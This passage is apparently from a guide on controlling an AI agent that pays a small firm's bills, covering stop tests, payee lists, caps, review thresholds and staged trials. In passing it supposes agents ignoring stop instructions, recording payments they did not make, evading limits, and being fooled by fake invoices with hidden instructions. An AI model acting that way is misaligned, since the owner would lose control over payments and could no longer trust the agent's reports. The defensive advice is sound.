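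**The owner needs a tested way to stop and replace the agent.** An agent may misunderstand an instruction to stop or not act on it, so the owner should cut off its access at the bank or card company. Ramp's *Virtual cards for AI agents* (2026) says a company can revoke an agent's card instantly without affecting its other payment methods. Every three months, the owner could switch off the agent's access, have it attempt a $1 payment, and confirm that the payment fails. The owner should also check for payments the agent has already scheduled, since these may still go out.

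The bookkeeper could then prepare the day's payments by hand for the owner to approve. This would show whether the firm still has the supplier list, the due dates and the skills it needs. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, warns that losing staff skills to automation can put business continuity at risk. A firm might need those skills at short notice if its bank blocked the agent.

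### A small account and a list of payees

The simplest way to limit the loss is to keep most of the money in an account the agent cannot use. The Office of the Washington State Auditor's *Segregation of Duties* (2019), a guide for very small local governments, suggests paying suppliers from a separate account to limit the funds available. The invented firm's 130 smaller bills come to $39,000 a month, or about $9,000 a week. The owner could top up the agent's account each week to no more than $15,000 and leave the rest in the main account.

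Giving the agent a small separate account limits its spending only if that account has no overdraft and no automatic transfers from the main one. It does not limit what the agent can order on credit, so the owner should approve any contract that commits the firm to future payments.

The bank or payment service should let the agent pay only the accounts on a list that the owner controls. A false invoice with a new account number would then fail even if it fooled the agent. The Washington guide recommends having management approve new suppliers and changes to existing ones, and periodically comparing suppliers' addresses and phone numbers with employees'. An employee who invents a supplier may give their own address or phone number.

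Before adding or changing a supplier's account number, someone should phone the supplier. Wells Fargo's *Tips to avoid business email compromise (BEC)* advises calling a known, verified phone number, never one that came with the request. For an existing supplier, the firm can use the phone number it had on file before the request arrived. For a new one, the FBI's *Business Email Compromise* advises looking the phone number up independently. The caller should ask the supplier to read out the account number, because a busy person may say yes without checking if the caller reads it to them. The owner should then personally enter the account number at the bank.

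A phone call protects against a criminal who impersonates a real supplier, but not against a fraudulent supplier. To guard against the latter, the owner needs evidence that the supplier exists and that the firm wanted what it sells.

### Tying approval to one exact payment

An owner's approval gives little protection if the agent can change the payment afterwards. Suppose the owner replies "yes" to a chat message about a $4,000 packaging bill, and the agent then sends the money to a different account. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a proposed design for controlling agents, avoids this by having the customer approve payments in the bank's own interface. Each approval covers one account, payee, amount, currency and date. Any change requires a new approval, and the agent has no login that can bypass this step.

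Some products, such as Meow's, make approval more convenient by moving it into a chat, though Crawford says sensitive actions go through a secure link. An owner who uses such a product should check that the payee and amount on the approval screen come from the bank's record, not from a message the agent wrote.

The bank or payment software should also check the payment again just before releasing it. Suppose the owner approves a bill on Monday for payment on Friday, then removes the supplier from the approved list on Wednesday because of a dispute. If the software relies on Monday's check, the supplier still gets paid. Kurz and colleagues simulated cases like this, including 123 in which the software should have blocked the payment. A version that reused earlier checks released 23 of those payments, while the versions that checked again at release blocked all 123. The researchers constructed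 the cases to test awkward timing, so the results do not show how often this happens at real firms.

Two payments that each fit within a limit can also exceed it together. In an example from the same paper, two payments of 40 both pass a check against a cap of 70, but they total 80. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system for agents, prevents this by reserving the money for one payment before it checks the next. A small firm can test its provider by setting a $70 cap and having the agent submit two $40 transfers to the firm's savings account at the same time.

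In *AESP*, if several rules match a payment, the most permissive one applies. An owner using a system like this might allow $10,000 payments for holiday stock in December, then forget to remove the rule. In March the agent could still make a $10,000 payment of that kind, even if the everyday limit was lower. Temporary permissions should therefore have an end date.

Sometimes the connection to the bank fails and the agent can't tell whether a payment went through. If it retries the payment, the firm may pay twice. *AI-GRACE* holds these payments until someone has compared the records, which at a small firm usually means checking the bank's website.

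### Dividing the work between two people

Segregation of duties is hard when the owner is the only other person in the office. For an accounting department of one, the Washington guide suggests that the clerk process invoices, prepare checks and draft the bank reconciliation. An overseer approves the invoices, signs the checks and reviews the reconciliation using a statement sent directly by the bank. The Alaska Department of Commerce's *Segregation of Duties in a Small Office* divides the work differently. The clerk authorises invoices and writes the checks, while the director processes the invoices and signs the checks. In both arrangements, neither person can complete a payment alone.

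An AI agent could take over much of the clerk's work. But if it can pay small bills without approval, it should not also reconcile the account, because it could hide or repeat its own mistakes. The hypothetical firm could divide the work as follows.

| Task | Owner and agent only | Owner, bookkeeper and agent |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm and add payees | Owner | Bookkeeper phones, owner adds |
| Prepare payments | Agent | Agent |
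| Approve large payments | Owner | Owner |
| Reconcile with the bank | Owner weekly, outside bookkeeper monthly | Bookkeeper weekly |
| Review the owner's own payments | Outside bookkeeper | Bookkeeper, and outside accountant yearly |

Whoever reconciles the account needs only read access to the bank. They should start from the bank's statement, because a list prepared by the agent may leave out a payment that needs checking. *The Small Business's Guide To Compensating Controls* (Williams, 2026) recommends looking for unfamiliar payees, unexpected transfers and unusual amounts, and asking why old differences are still unresolved. The reviewer then initials and dates the page as a record of the check.

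Vlad Stan, the founder and only employee of the children's learning platform Kubrio, already works almost entirely with agents. One sends him a report each morning on balances, failed payments and refunds, according to The Paypers' *Stripe launches Treasury for AI agents*. Stan plans to have the agent pay contractors, but he will still approve every payment. Such a report can alert an owner to a problem quickly, but it does not replace the bank's own statement, because an agent that recorded a payment wrongly might report it wrongly too.

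An outside bookkeeper costs money but does not depend on the owner for a salary. This matters most if the firm has an outside investor, because without a bookkeeper like this the owner can pay themselves unnoticed.

### When a review is worth the time

The owner can't examine every payment carefully, so the firm needs a rule for choosing which ones to review. Let A be the amount of a payment and c the cost of reviewing it. Let p be the chance that the agent got the payment wrong, s the share of wrong payments that the reviewer catches, and r the share of the money that the firm would recover anyway.

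A review prevents a loss only if the payment is wrong, the reviewer notices, and the firm would not have recovered the money. Its average benefit is therefore A × p × s × (1 − r). The review is worth its cost when this is more than c, which means that:

A > c / (p × s × (1 − r))

Suppose a review takes the owner four minutes, which costs $4 at $60 an hour. Suppose also that the agent gets 0.5% of payments wrong, the owner catches 60% of those, and the firm would recover 20% of the money without a review. The threshold above which a payment is worth reviewing is then $4 / (0.005 × 0.6 × 0.8), or about $1,667.

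All four inputs are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. Each row of the table after the first changes one assumption and keeps the others the same.

| Assumption | Review payments above |
|---|---|
| Starting figures | $1,667 |
| The firm can recover nothing, as with some wires | $1,333 |
| The agent gets only 0.1% of payments wrong | $8,333 |
| The reviewer catches only 13.6% of errors | $7,353 |
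| The payee is new, and 5% of such payments are wrong | $167 |

A careless reviewer raises the threshold to $7,353 because the review achieves less, not because the payments are safer. An owner with a careless reviewer should improve the reviews before reducing their number. The figure for new payees is a good reason to check nearly all payments to them, whatever the amount.

A firm should replace these assumptions with figures from its own records. Vendors' figures are of limited help. BILL, an American company that handles payments for small businesses, says it flagged about $1.5 billion of customers' payments in its 2026 financial year. But that total combines simple mistakes with payments that were merely unusual, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate.

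*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a broader rule that an agent must ask a person if its confidence is low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a set limit. The guide counts purchases as irreversible, so a firm that followed the rule literally would need a person to approve every one. The formula instead uses r to treat reversibility as a matter of degree. Low confidence is a good reason to ask for a review, but high confidence should never override a limit, because a convincing fake invoice may make the agent more confident.

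### Why the firm also needs a total cap

The formula treats errors as accidents that are equally likely at any amount, but criminals can choose the amount. If they guess that the agent pays bills under $1,667 by itself, they can send several $1,500 invoices, and the owner will review none of them. Dishonest employees could do the same and may know the exact threshold.

Criminals who take over an account can also split the theft into smaller transfers. According to the FBI's report, such cases can involve 50 or more simultaneous transfers to different accounts. At $1,500 each, 50 transfers would take $75,000 from the invented firm, or 42% of its cash, without any payment reaching the review threshold.

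The firm therefore needs a cap on the total as well. If the bank limits the agent to $3,000 a day and someone reconciles the account every five working days, the agent can spend at most $15,000 between checks, or about 8% of the firm's $180,000. The daily cap and the interval are both assumptions the owner can adjust. The agent's ordinary bills average just under $1,900 per working day, so the cap leaves some room for busy days.

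Card payments also go through at weekends, so seven days at $3,000 would come to $21,000. A weekly cap of $15,000 would prevent this, as would keeping no more than $15,000 in the agent's account between reconciliations. *AESP* applies daily, weekly and monthly totals together. According to Ramp, some agent cards can also limit the number of payments in a given period, which would help against a rapid series of small transfers.

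The $15,000 figure holds only if the reconciliation catches the theft. If a fake invoice looks genuine and the reviewer accepts it, the next week's $15,000 is also at risk. Reviewing a few small payments at random each week would make this less likely, and no payment would be small enough for criminals or employees to be sure it would go unchecked.

### What the AI may do and what a person must do

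Under these rules, the AI's authority depends on the kind of payment. The amounts below are examples for the invented firm and would change with its cash and error rates.

| Decision | What the AI may do | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Bills from approved payees | Pay alone up to $1,667, within the total caps, if the bill matches an order and a delivery | Approve larger bills and any new contract; reconcile weekly |
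| Refunds to customers | Pay alone up to $100, to the original card or account and for no more than the customer paid | Approve larger refunds; review the monthly total |
| New payees and changed bank details | Collect the details and point out inconsistencies | Phone a known number, then add or change the payee at the bank |
| Payroll and tax | Calculate, prepare the payments and list changes since last time | Approve every payroll and tax payment |
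| Borrowing | Compare offers and forecast repayments | Decide whether to borrow, and sign |
| Owner withdrawals | Forecast how much cash would remain | The owner decides and makes the transfer; a bookkeeper records and reviews it |

Refunds need their own limit because the agent may give back too much money, and because an employee can disguise a theft as a refund. Requiring the agent to send refunds to the original payment method would make such a theft harder.

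Letting an agent pay wages alone is risky, even though payroll is repetitive. A small change to an employee's bank details can send a month's wages to a criminal, and an owner may be personally liable for unpaid payroll taxes. Williams recommends concentrating on what has changed since the previous payroll. If only one of 12 employees has a new account number, the owner can phone that person and check the other 11 more quickly.

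One existing product divides payroll this way. Anthropic's *How Qonto delegates financial admin for small businesses with Claude* describes a European business-banking app whose agents prepare 15 or 20 salary transfers from a set of payslips for the customer to review and approve together. Approving many transfers at once saves time but makes it easier to overlook one wrong account number among 20.

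Even a sole owner should make their withdrawals personally, from the main account. Criminals often impersonate owners, and an agent that could send money to the owner on request would be an obvious target.

### Widening the agent's authority

A firm should at first give the agent less authority than the table allows. For the first month, the agent could recommend payments while the owner makes them. It could then prepare payments for approval, and later pay bills under $300 from long-standing suppliers. If this goes well, the owner could raise the limit towards $1,667.

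This fits guidance that cyber security agencies in several countries published in May 2026. ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian agency, advises organisations to introduce agents in stages and limit them to low-risk tasks. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* explains that autonomy should expand only as security controls mature. Before giving an agent more autonomy, the owner should therefore have confirmed that the bank enforces the limits and that the stop works, as well as having seen a good payment record.

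A trial with no errors still leaves considerable doubt about the error rate. If the agent got 1% of payments wrong, the chance of 300 correct payments in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 300 payments without an error, the owner can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1%. At 130 payments a month, a 1% error rate would mean about 16 wrong payments a year. Lowering the upper limit to 0.5% would take about 600 error-free payments, or nearly five months.

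This calculation assumes that payments are similar, that errors are independent, and that someone has checked every payment in the trial. If a payment goes unchecked, any mistake in it counts as a success. The owner therefore has to check more during the trial than afterwards.

Requiring a perfect record would also reject many acceptable agents. An agent that gets 0.5% of payments wrong, as the threshold calculation assumes, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 payments without an error. The owner should instead look at the cause of each mistake. If the agent misreads one supplier's date format, the firm can correct the problem and continue. If the agent records a payment it did not make, or tries to get around a limit, it should go back to asking for approval, even if the sum was small.

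A clean trial is also weak evidence that the agent can resist fraud unless it includes planted false invoices, some with hidden instructions. When the owner widens the agent's authority, it is best to change one limit at a time, so that the cause of any new problem is easier to find. A new model or a major change to the agent's tools should start a new trial.

### Whether the controls cost too much

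The most practical objection to these controls is that they use up the time a small firm adopted an agent to save. PYMNTS warns of hidden costs from identity checks, oversight and liability when agents make payments.

Even without an agent, a firm should phone suppliers about new bank details, check the payroll and reconcile its accounts. The extra work of using an agent is mainly setting up the separate account, the logins and the limits, running the trial, and testing that the firm can stop the agent.

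Suppose the setup and the trial take ten hours of the owner's time, which cost $600 at $60 an hour, and the regular tests cost $10 a month. The firm's savings depend on how the owner would otherwise have approved the 130 small bills.

If the owner would have spent 30 seconds reviewing each payment, letting the agent pay without review saves 65 minutes a month, worth $65. After subtracting $10 a month for tests, the firm recovers its $600 in about 11 months. If the owner would have spent four minutes on each payment, the saving is $520 a month. Under the earlier assumptions, those careful reviews would have prevented only about $94 of losses a month, so they were not worth doing.

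The result is different for a firm with 20 small bills a month. Approving them at 30 seconds each takes ten minutes, or $10 of the owner's time, and the cost of testing the agent would cancel out that saving. That firm should let the agent prepare the payments and have the owner approve them all. Qonto's customers already work this way, and the company says its agents make transfers twice as fast. The figure comes from a vendor's case study, but it is plausible because the agent does most of the clerical work.

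Another objection is that caps delay legitimate payments. If $5,000 of small bills fall due on the last day of the month, the agent can pay only $3,000 of them that day. It could avoid most delays by paying some bills a day or two early, and the owner could pay an urgent one from the main account. Some conflict between speed and safety would remain. A $2,000 daily cap with a reconciliation every three working days would reduce the exposure to $6,000, but it would delay more bills and give the bookkeeper more work.

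An owner might object that $15,000 is too much to risk to save $55 a month. This is reasonable if a theft of that size is at all likely. A 1% chance each year of losing $15,000 costs $150 a year on average, well below the $660 saved, but a 5% chance costs $750, which is more than the savings. A firm that can't enforce a payee list, or whose email has already been hacked, may well face the higher risk and should keep approving each payment.

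Busy people also skip routine checks, and the weekly reconciliation is the easiest to put off. To make it harder to skip, the owner can refill the agent's account only after seeing the bookkeeper's signed reconciliation. If the reconciliation isn't done, the agent will run out of money within a week or two and suppliers will start to complain.
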